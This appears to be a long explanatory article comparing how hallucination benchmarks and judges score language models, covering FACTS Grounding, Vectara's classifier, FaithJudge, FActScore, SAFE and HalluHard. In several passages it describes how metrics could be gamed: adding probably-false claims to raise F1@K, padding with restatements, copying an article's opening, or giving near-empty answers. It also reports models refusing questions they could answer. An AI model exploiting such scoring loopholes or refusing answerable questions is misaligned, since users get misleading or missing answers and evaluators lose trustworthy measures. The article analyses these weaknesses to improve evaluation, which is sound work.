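It is also unclear how much hallucination the scoring explains. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under all-or-nothing grading, but they do not measure how far hallucination would fall if the grading changed. In their theory, the errors originate in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could use to work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts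 that a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues think accuracy scores discourage this.

To decline at the right moments, a model also needs some sense of how likely its answer is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each SimpleQA answer, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models were consistently overconfident. OpenAI argues that recognising one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some must judge whether it knows enough. LFM3-1.7B's low hallucination rate is consistent with this argument.

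### What the model could have learned

AA-Omniscience counts a wrong answer towards the hallucination rate whatever caused it. Bang and colleagues object to this kind of count, because their narrower definition excludes errors that match the training data.

The definition also shapes their test. They write short questions from Wikipedia pages, which stand in for training data, and generate new questions for each evaluation so that models cannot have memorised them. Since the model should be able to answer, they count an abstention as a failure, which they call a "false refusal", whereas AA-Omniscience treats it as neutral. In their results, GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong.

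Some test questions are about things that do not exist, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong with an invented name. Any description the model gives of them is a hallucination. Llama 3.1 405B treated the invented things as real in 7% of cases, GPT-4o in 42% and the small Mistral 7B in 86%. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA contain no such questions, because each of their questions needs a stored correct answer.

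Bang and colleagues accept SimpleQA as a rough test of hallucination in their narrower sense, because around 80% of its questions come from Wikipedia. They reject benchmarks about recent news, where a model may be wrong only because its training ended too early. AA-Omniscience falls between the two. Fewer than 2% of its original questions were about facts that first became public in 2025, so early training cut-offs explain few of the errors. But outsiders cannot tell whether a given model's training data covered that Privy Council case.

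### What a stored answer leaves out

As in the Forth Bridge example, a stored answer covers only what the question asked. Haas and colleagues describe a reply that correctly names Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam but adds that he served until May 1950, while the question implies that his term ended in May 1949. The reply passes whichever date is right because, under their revised prompt, the grader considers only the part that answers the question. AA-Omniscience largely avoids this problem by asking for only the answer, but its scores therefore don't measure what a model would add in an ordinary conversation.

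Stored answers can also be outdated or disputed. Bang and colleagues found both problems in TruthfulQA, an older benchmark about common misconceptions. One stored answer says that recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries, which was wrong for a time after Thailand decriminalised it. Another says there is no strong evidence that kindergarten is important to children's development, which some studies dispute. A better-informed model can lose points on such questions. SimpleQA's rule against changing answers guards against outdated answers but not disputed ones. For example, Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

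Saturation is harder to avoid, because any fixed set of questions becomes less informative as models improve. AA-Omniscience needed a new set within a year. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private and publishes a sample. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with a correlation of 0.991. This shows that the sample is representative, but because the public questions had only just appeared, it doesn't rule out later training on them.

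The largest gap concerns long responses. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones, and HalluLens gives some reason to doubt it. Among 13 models, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest share of wrong answers on the short questions it attempted. It came fourth when the same models wrote longer answers. Wikipedia supported 57% of its claims, compared with 71% of GPT-4o's. It refused 57% of the short questions but only 9% of the prompts for long answers. Part of that drop may come from the choice of subjects, since Bang and colleagues left the most obscure pages out of the long-answer test. But a model writing several paragraphs also has to decide which claims to leave out, and a test with one stored answer per question cannot score those decisions.

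## FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard: answers checked against a supplied document

A supplied document can be used to check a whole response, including the parts that a stored answer would leave unchecked. The model receives a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document, which must support every statement in the response. Two public leaderboards work this way. Google's FACTS Grounding uses general-purpose language models as judges. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, scores summaries with a small model trained to detect hallucinations.

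### How FACTS Grounding scores a response

The current version of FACTS Grounding, from December 2025, keeps the original prompts but changes the judges (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). There are 860 public prompts and 859 private ones, according to *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. In one prompt, the document is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how they work and how they could affect current window cleaners.

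People wrote the prompts, under instructions to avoid requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. This makes the verdicts simpler, but it also excludes questions that a reader of a financial report might well ask, such as what percentage revenue fell by.

Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read each response and give it a single verdict. A response passes if the document supports every claim that needs support, so one unsupported claim makes it fail.

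A model could pass this check by saying almost nothing, so the same two judges also decide whether the response adequately answers the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told that it is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". The document supports this, but the user learns nothing about costs or wildlife. The benchmark counts such a response as inaccurate. If a model scores 70%, the other 30% of its responses may therefore include some that contained no hallucinations but didn't adequately answer the request.

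Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it passes. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores, so a response that only one judge passes counts half as much as one that both pass.

Google uses judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own output. *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways* noted that critics might wonder why Gemini models held the top three places on the first leaderboard. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the Gemini judge passed ten percentage points too many of Gemini's responses, Gemini's final score would still be five points too high. The original panel also included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did worse than the new judges when Cheng and colleagues compared candidates, but they list no newer Claude model among those they tried. Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google,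 holds the private prompts and runs the tests (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Vectara's classifier and its new dataset

Vectara's leaderboard, which began in 2023, asks every model to summarise the same articles. Its judge is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), named after Simon Hughes, who led its development. HHEM is a classifier, so it writes no reasoning. It reads an article and a summary and produces a number between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary below 0.5 as hallucinated:

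hallucination rate = summaries scored below 0.5 / articles the model summarised

This rate excludes refusals. Vectara reports them separately through an *answer rate*, because a model could otherwise improve its ranking by refusing the difficult articles.

The original dataset had 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Their median length was only about 217 words (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). As models improved, the best ones came to have similar scores. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the dataset with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, covering fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes roughly half of them as high-complexity, including a chip manual's description of which pins control the start-up sequence.

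Hallucination rates rose on the new articles. When the new version of the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. All of these models are now well behind the best current ones.

A higher rate on the new dataset doesn't show that a model has become worse, because Vectara also changed the prompt and the classifier has changed. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard* preserves a description from August 2025, before the launch, that lists HHEM-2.1. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3, a commercial version, in May 2026.

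Summary length also affects the comparison, because one unsupported claim makes a whole summary count as a failure and longer summaries have more chances to include one. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims fails about 5% of the time and one with twenty claims about 18%. Vectara found that hallucination rates tend to rise with the length of the article. Its prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries. Some of the rise may therefore come from summaries containing more claims rather than from articles being harder to read.

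Vectara doesn't publish the articles, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking individual verdicts. Anyone can run the open classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, on their own documents, though DEV.co warns that the results may differ from the published rankings.

### How often the judges agree with people

Cheng and colleagues tested their judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. They published accuracy, precision and recall, which are enough to work out the underlying counts. The human raters found 252 responses fully supported by the document and the other 68 not fully supported.

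| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported responses it failed, out of 68 | 33 (49%) | 46 (68%) |
| Supported responses it wrongly failed, out of 252 | 42 (17%) | 69 (27%) |
| Share of its failing verdicts that were right | 44% | 40% |

These results are weak. Of the responses each judge failed, the human raters had found more than half fully supported. Passing every response would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two kinds of response, so passing everything scores only 44 out of 100, while the two judges score about 65.

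The errors also affect what a final score means. On these 320 responses, the two judges' average pass rate was 70%, nine points below the human figure. If they made errors at the same rates elsewhere, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 78%. The highest score in the December 2025 results was 74%, so there may be less room for improvement than that score suggests. With the same error rates and no adequacy check, a model that added something unsupported to every response would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, so either the error rates vary or the adequacy check has a large effect. The sample included only 68 unsupported responses, so the 49% in the table could be off by about 12 points either way.

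The main evidence on HHEM comes from Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara. They compared detectors with human labels on several datasets, two of which matter most here. For *RAGTruth*, annotators marked the hallucinations in responses from six older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. For *FaithBench*, ten models each summarized the same 75 articles, producing 750 summaries. Its makers deliberately made it hard by picking articles on which automatic detectors disagreed.

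FaithBench also uses four labels rather than two. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the article or has no support in it. A "benign" one is missing from the article but fits general knowledge, and a "questionable" one may or may not count as a hallucination. By majority label, 396 summaries were unwanted, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 203 consistent with the article.

Tamber and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries, although its training data included part of RAGTruth. GPT-4o, given FACTS Grounding's prompt, scored 82.6% on the same summaries. On FaithBench, excluding benign and questionable cases, HHEM scored 52.6% and GPT-4o 65.9%.

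FaithBench is a slightly unfair test of HHEM, because its articles were chosen based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. HHEM scored higher, at 66.7%, when another model first split the summaries into separate claims. The published scores imply that when HHEM judged whole summaries, it caught fewer than one in ten of the unwanted hallucinations and passed nearly all the faithful summaries.

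A leaderboard rate of 3.3% leaves little room for false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many hallucinations the classifier could have missed. The newer HHEM-2.3 may miss fewer, but Tamber and colleagues didn't test it.

### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled mistakes

Tamber and colleagues' remedy is *FaithJudge*, which shows a model judge human-labelled responses from other models to the same document before it decides. These examples include the words that annotators marked as hallucinated, the relevant part of the source, and the label.

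Suppose an article reports that police questioned a man, but an earlier summary says they arrested him, and annotators have marked "arrested" as unwanted. If a new summary of the article also mentions an arrest, the judge already has an explanation of that mistake, so it doesn't have to detect without help that the verb is too strong.

Tamber and colleagues tested the method on FaithBench, using OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting as the judge. For each summary, they included the other nine summaries of the same article, with their labels, in the prompt. The judge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted cases and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The same model with FACTS Grounding's prompt and no labelled examples reached 68.8%. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but passed slightly fewer faithful summaries.

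They then compared the two prompts on a wider range of material, again with o3-mini as the judge. The RAGTruth part used up to 150 sources for each of three tasks, one of which was writing an overview of a business from structured data.

| Material | FACTS Grounding's prompt | FaithJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
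| RAGTruth business overviews | 75.1% | 85.1% |

The figures are balanced accuracy. FaithJudge scores lower on FaithBench here than the 84% above because this comparison counts benign and questionable cases as hallucinations, and the human annotators agreed least on these cases. Tamber and colleagues also found some clear mistakes in FaithBench's labels, so no judge could be expected to reach 100%.

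FaithJudge works only for documents that people have already annotated, so it can't check an answer about a new contract. It may also become less useful on those documents over time, because its labelled examples show mistakes that older models made and won't help it catch a newer model that misreads a different sentence.

The measured hallucination rate still depends heavily on the choice of judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models use FaithJudge on the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 31 of its own responses as hallucinated (6%), o3-mini labelled 52 (10%) and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 71 (14%).

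The choice of documents affects the measured rate even more. With o3-mini as the judge, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 18 of 72 FaithBench summaries but in only one of 139 answers to RAGTruth questions. Its overall rate of 7.6% describes neither task well. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a later version at 6.65% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.26%, a difference of two responses out of 511.

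### Errors that a better judge would not fix

Even a judge that always agreed with the annotators would give some verdicts readers might find strange. Vectara's prompt forbids using internal knowledge, so a strict judge should fail a summary that adds a true fact missing from the source, such as the one that correctly placed Marl Park's chameleon in Cardiff. In practice, the verdict on such additions is hard to predict. FaithJudge flagged 34 of FaithBench's 84 benign cases and passed the other 50. Some model judges may pass a true addition because they rely on knowledge from training, as the judges in *Judging Against the Reference* did.

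The opposite problem arises when the document is wrong. If a typo in a hospital's discharge letter changes "four tablets a day" to "forty", a summary that repeats "forty" passes, and one that corrects it to "four" without comment fails.

Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also avoid hallucination by copying all or part of the article. Vectara's 20% limit rules out copying the whole article, but a model could still copy the first fifth. The result would often be a poor summary, and it could also mislead. For example, an article might open with a company's announcement that its drug halves deaths, and later report that regulators found the trial data to be invented. Every word of a summary that copied only the opening would be faithful to the article, but someone who read only that summary would believe that the drug works.

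Very short responses benefit from the same gap. The original leaderboard treated responses of five words or fewer as refusals, so the six-word response "The passage is about panic attacks" would have counted as a summary. It should also pass as faithful if panic attacks are the subject. FACTS Grounding has its adequacy check for such cases. FaithJudge's leaderboard flags responses that fail to summarise the article in any meaningful way and counts them as hallucinated. This penalises empty answers but makes "hallucination rate" a slightly misleading name.

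### When the document is the authority

For many tasks, it is right to check an answer against the document without checking whether the document is true. A tenant who asks how much notice their lease requires needs the figure in the lease. If the lease says three months and the model answers "one month" because most leases in its training data said that, the tenant may lose two months' rent. A test based on world knowledge could not catch this error, because the tenant's lease is not in any encyclopedia or search engine.

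A doctor might ask a model to summarize a medical record that mistakenly says "forty tablets" instead of "four". If the model silently corrects the figure, the summary looks fine, but the mistake stays in the record, where a nurse or pharmacist may act on it. A faithful summary would keep "forty" and give the doctor a chance to notice the error.

The defence is limited because a document is authoritative only on some questions. The lease shows what the tenant and the landlord agreed, but the law may override its terms. Similarly, the patient may be taking different medicines from those someone wrote down in the record. If the tenant asks "How much notice do I have to give?", an answer faithful to the lease could be legally wrong, and neither leaderboard would detect the error.

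The best response to the mistyped letter would report "forty tablets a day" and warn that the dose looks like an error. That warning draws on knowledge from outside the letter, so a judge applying FACTS Grounding's rule literally could fail the response.

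## FActScore, SAFE and HalluHard: long answers checked claim by claim

FACTS Grounding and Vectara give each response a single verdict, so a biography with one wrong date fails just like one that is entirely wrong. Checking each atomic claim separately distinguishes the two. It also works for long answers written without a source document, because the evaluator can look for evidence after the model has answered.

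### From a paragraph to a score

Take the earlier answer, "The Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1890. Thomas Bouch designed it." A language model splits it into atomic claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, which here means replacing "it" with "the Forth Bridge". A search program then supplies evidence for each claim, and a judge labels the claim supported or not supported. With *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, the simplest score is factual precision:

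precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

Splitting the answer into the opening date and the designer gives one supported claim out of two, or 50%. A splitter that also lists "The Forth Bridge is in Scotland" gives two out of three, or 67%, for the same answer. Precision scores are therefore comparable only if every model's answers go through the same splitter.

### FActScore: biographies checked against Wikipedia

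Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established claim-by-claim checking with biographies in *FActScore*. They asked three systems to write about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the atomic claims in each biography. Annotators corrected the list, and a second group looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia. Where two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

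| System | Claims per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI, with search | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5 |

The scores exclude abstentions, but they match the other columns only if irrelevant claims are counted in the denominator. PerplexityAI scored 71.5, and would have scored about 85 without its irrelevant claims, which it often copied from search results. Those claims account for more than half of the points it lost, so its score doesn't mean that 28.5% of its claims were false.

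ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also did worse towards the end of a biography, a decline that a test of short answers would miss. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies start with basic facts, such as nationality and profession, which are common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones.

FActScore then replaced the human annotators with a model judge, and tested it with and without passages from Wikipedia. With ChatGPT as the judge and no passages, the estimated scores were 82 for InstructGPT, 90 for ChatGPT and 75 for PerplexityAI. This put PerplexityAI last, although it came first in the human evaluation. With passages, the estimates were 48, 65 and 72, which matched the human ranking and were much closer to the human scores.

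Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for automatic checking. This rate is the difference between the estimated score and the human score, so a checker that wrongly passes ten claims and wrongly fails ten others has an error rate of zero. No single version of the checker stayed below 2% for all three systems. The version that came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI.

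### SAFE and the reward for saying more

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues checked claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. They also released LongFact, a set of model-written prompts that ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular things, such as people or places. As Fan, Delsad and colleagues explain in *HALLUHARD* (2026), Wei's checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), writes a search query for a claim, reads the short snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

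The LongFact team compared SAFE's labels with the human labels from FActScore and found that they agreed on 72% of claims. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76 cases and the annotators right in 19. This is good evidence that SAFE can be more accurate than hired annotators. However, the annotators had used only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web, so SAFE was probably right in some cases because it had a better reference. The test also couldn't reveal claims that SAFE and the annotators both got wrong.

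Precision alone gives no credit for useful detail. When Min and colleagues ran their automatic checker on more models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models, both had a precision of about 40%. But Vicuna's biographies contained 46 claims on average and Alpaca's only 17. The LongFact team therefore proposed F1@K, which adds a target number of supported claims, *K*:

recall at *K* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

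F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a response has no supported claims, its score is 0. With *K* set to 64, two invented responses compare as follows:

| | Supported | Not supported | Precision | Recall at 64 | F1@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response A | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Response B | 50 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A has higher precision, but B has a much higher F1@64. A has the higher F1 for any target *K* up to 18, and B does from 19 upwards. The right target depends on how much detail the reader wants. B also contains five times as many unsupported claims as A, which could matter more than the extra detail if the question is about medicine.

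As long as a response has no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2*S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*)

F1@64 has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score and the same loophole. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. That threshold is 19% for response A and 37% for response B. Training a model to maximise F1@64 could therefore reward it for adding claims that are probably false.

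### HalluHard: every claim needs a source

LongFact has become too easy for strong models. Fan and colleagues note that hallucination rates on it fell to around 1% with OpenAI's GPT-5 models, even without web browsing. They built HalluHard as a harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One of the legal questions is about a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The question is whether the witness may testify to this.

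The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, so that models could have seen them in training. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations, and the other half have more than 1,000.

In law, research and medicine, the prompt requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims. The judge counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time, so the paper doesn't support the claim.

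SAFE could easily get such a claim wrong, because a search snippet may not include the relevant sentence. HalluHard's judge opens web pages and PDFs, and searches for up to five rounds until it has enough evidence. To test the judge, two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. HalluHard's judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, and SAFE matched it 81.8% of the time. The difference is only seven or eight claims, all from answers about academic papers, where access to the full text should help most.

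The judge evaluates each programming response as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier. It checks for packages, imports and functions that don't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, which sounds plausible but isn't in the pandas library.

Fan and colleagues tested models released between August and December 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. The table gives some of their hallucination rates. The programming rates are percentages of whole responses, while the rates in the other three fields are percentages of the claims checked, so the average combines two kinds of rate.

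| Model | Average | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 configurations in the main results. Search halved the model's overall rate but slightly raised its rate in programming. Search also slightly raised GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in law.

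In the research results, GPT-5.2-thinking without search cited a source that didn't exist or didn't match the description in 28.1% of its claims. With search, this fell to 6.4%. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source but were not supported by it. This share barely changed for GPT, from about 47% to 46%, but fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude Opus 4.5. So search let both models find real papers, but only Claude became much better at describing them. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources.

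These rates don't measure how often the models said something false. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim that its source only partly supports. For legal citations, the judge is instructed to reject a reference if any detail is wrong, even the year. A false claim with no citation isn't counted, because the judge extracts only claims that come with a source.

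The judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each response. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes models comparable even if some write fewer claims, but sampling still favors cautious models. A response with five correct claims has a hallucination rate of 0%. If the model adds ten more claims and half of them are wrong, the expected rate rises to 33%, even though the longer response contains twice as many correct claims.

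### What a conversation adds

In HalluHard, a second language model plays the user. It writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three answers. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise with each turn.

Fan and colleagues think this happens because models build on their own earlier mistakes. They found that some false references from the first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In the research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references (20%), but Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256 (4%), which seems too few to explain much of the rise for Claude. The follow-up questions may simply have been harder. In law, for example, the simulated user was told to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. In programming, where later questions tended to narrow to one function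 or bug, the rate went down.

Correcting the first answer and then asking the same follow-up could separate the two explanations. If the second answer improved, the earlier mistake had made it worse.

A conversation can expose errors that a single answer can't. If a model says that Thomas Bouch designed the Forth Bridge, the user might ask, "What else did he design?" The model could correctly reply that Bouch designed the first Tay Bridge, but the user wanted to know about the designer of the Forth Bridge, who wasn't Bouch. HalluHard's judge checks claims one at a time, so it would still pass the second answer if that answer had a good source. Testing for this kind of error would mean checking whether the model corrects its earlier answer.

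### How OpenAI checks realistic prompts

Benchmark questions may differ from what people ask, so OpenAI also tests its models on prompts from ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access listed the claims in each response and marked major and minor errors. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for its predecessor, o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower.

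People who independently checked the claims extracted by the judge agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, much as the LongFact team had found with SAFE. But the people assessed only those claims, so the comparison couldn't detect errors in claims the judge had failed to extract.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, fact-heavy prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, and questions about medicine, law and finance. The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only by about 30% on the other two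 sets.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only on flagged conversations. It adds a second measure, whether Astra repeats the error the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The second measure is close to a stored-answer test, because the judge is told in advance which mistake to look for.

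Flagged conversations are useful because a real person noticed the error, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed, which may do more harm. They can also make a new model look better than it is, because they come from users of earlier models and over-represent questions that those models got wrong. A new model that is equally reliable overall but makes different mistakes would score better on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are much higher than in ordinary use.

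### When "unsupported" doesn't mean false

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had labelled as unsupported. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven others, the page didn't mention something it would probably have included if it were true, such as a film role. One of these claims, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, may well be true, because a Wikipedia page needn't list every donation.

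Three more of the 30 labels were the annotators' mistakes. They had rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because Arbore's page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did. Five of the remaining claims were matters of opinion, such as a journalist's tribute to Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had copied without attribution.

Every person in FActScore has a Wikipedia page. A checker limited to Wikipedia would be much less useful for a local councillor without one, because it would reject true and false claims alike. This gap is serious because models also tend to guess about obscure subjects. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about real but little-known ones. They suggest that a model has often seen some trace of an obscure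 real work, which is enough to encourage a guess.

Web search covers more subjects, but its results can give false confidence. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that several retrieved results may be copies of one article. If a news agency gets a date wrong and four newspapers reprint the story, a judge that counts sources will rate the wrong date as strongly supported.

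A third label helps when the evidence doesn't show whether a claim is true or false. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore prompts, the judge could mark a claim as true, false or unsure. The "unsure" label resembles the "unknown" value in Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination.

### Splitting and padding

The splitter can introduce errors of its own. "Some people think Thomas Bouch designed the Forth Bridge" is a reasonable sentence, but if the splitter drops the first three words, the judge will reject a claim that the model never made. The splitter can also hide an error. "John Fowler designed the Forth Bridge without help" is false, but it could pass if the splitter shortens it to "John Fowler designed the Forth Bridge".

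Repetition can also inflate a score. An answer with six supported claims and four unsupported ones has a precision of 60%. If the model adds ten restatements of its true claims and the splitter counts each one separately, the answer has 16 supported claims and four unsupported ones. Its precision rises to 80%, and its F1@64 rises from 0.16 to 0.38. These are the same scores as response A's, although the reader has learned only six true things. F1@K was meant to reward detail, but unless the checker removes duplicates, padding raises it more than it raises precision.

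Checking claims separately can also miss an error that merges two people into one. Two Victorian engineers were called John Fowler. One helped design the Forth Bridge, and the other pioneered ploughing by steam engine. A biography that credits one man with both achievements is wrong, but a search for either claim will find a John Fowler who fits. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to check that all the evidence is about the same person.

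### True claims that mislead together

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. In an answer about a medicine, a wrong dose therefore lowers the score no more than a wrong approval date. OpenAI's distinction between major and minor errors partly addresses this, though someone still has to decide which errors are major.

Omissions are harder to score because there is no claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It gives the start of her reign, then describes how her father annulled his marriage to her mother, how she lost her place in the succession, and how her half-brother became king. It ends with her humiliation at being declared illegitimate. Its precision is high, but it never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen.

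F1@K would penalize the biography only for being short. Twenty extra facts about Mary's clothes and houses would raise its score as much as twenty about her path to the throne. Catching the omission requires a list of what a good answer should include. Fan and colleagues describe a benchmark, KnowMT-Bench, that checks conversations for such "must-have" facts. Such a list is again a stored answer, only longer, and somebody has to decide what belongs on it for every question before the test begins.

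## Judges who see only the question and the answer

A judge, either a person or a language model, can also grade a response without a stored answer, a document or search results. The judge reads only the question and the response, then gives a verdict. This may be a yes or no, a score out of ten, or a choice between two responses. HaluEval's basic test worked this way.

Suppose a response says that Thomas Bouch died in 1880 and gave a speech when the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. A careful judge can reject this without knowing anything about Bouch or the bridge. But if the response says only that Bouch designed the bridge, it contains no contradiction to notice, so the verdict depends on what the judge already knows.

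A cautious answer can also be wrong in a way that the judge can't detect. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who wanted to know what it costs, on average, to build another storey onto a house. The system had three retrieved passages to draw on, but it replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A model judge given only this reply found no errors in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

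### Human readers and confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people miss errors. They had five language models, all now very old, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. In some prompts they asked for a cautious, unsure tone, and in others for an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers, who did not see the tone instructions, marked the errors in each response. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

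The table gives the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. Crowdworkers reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious responses, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones.

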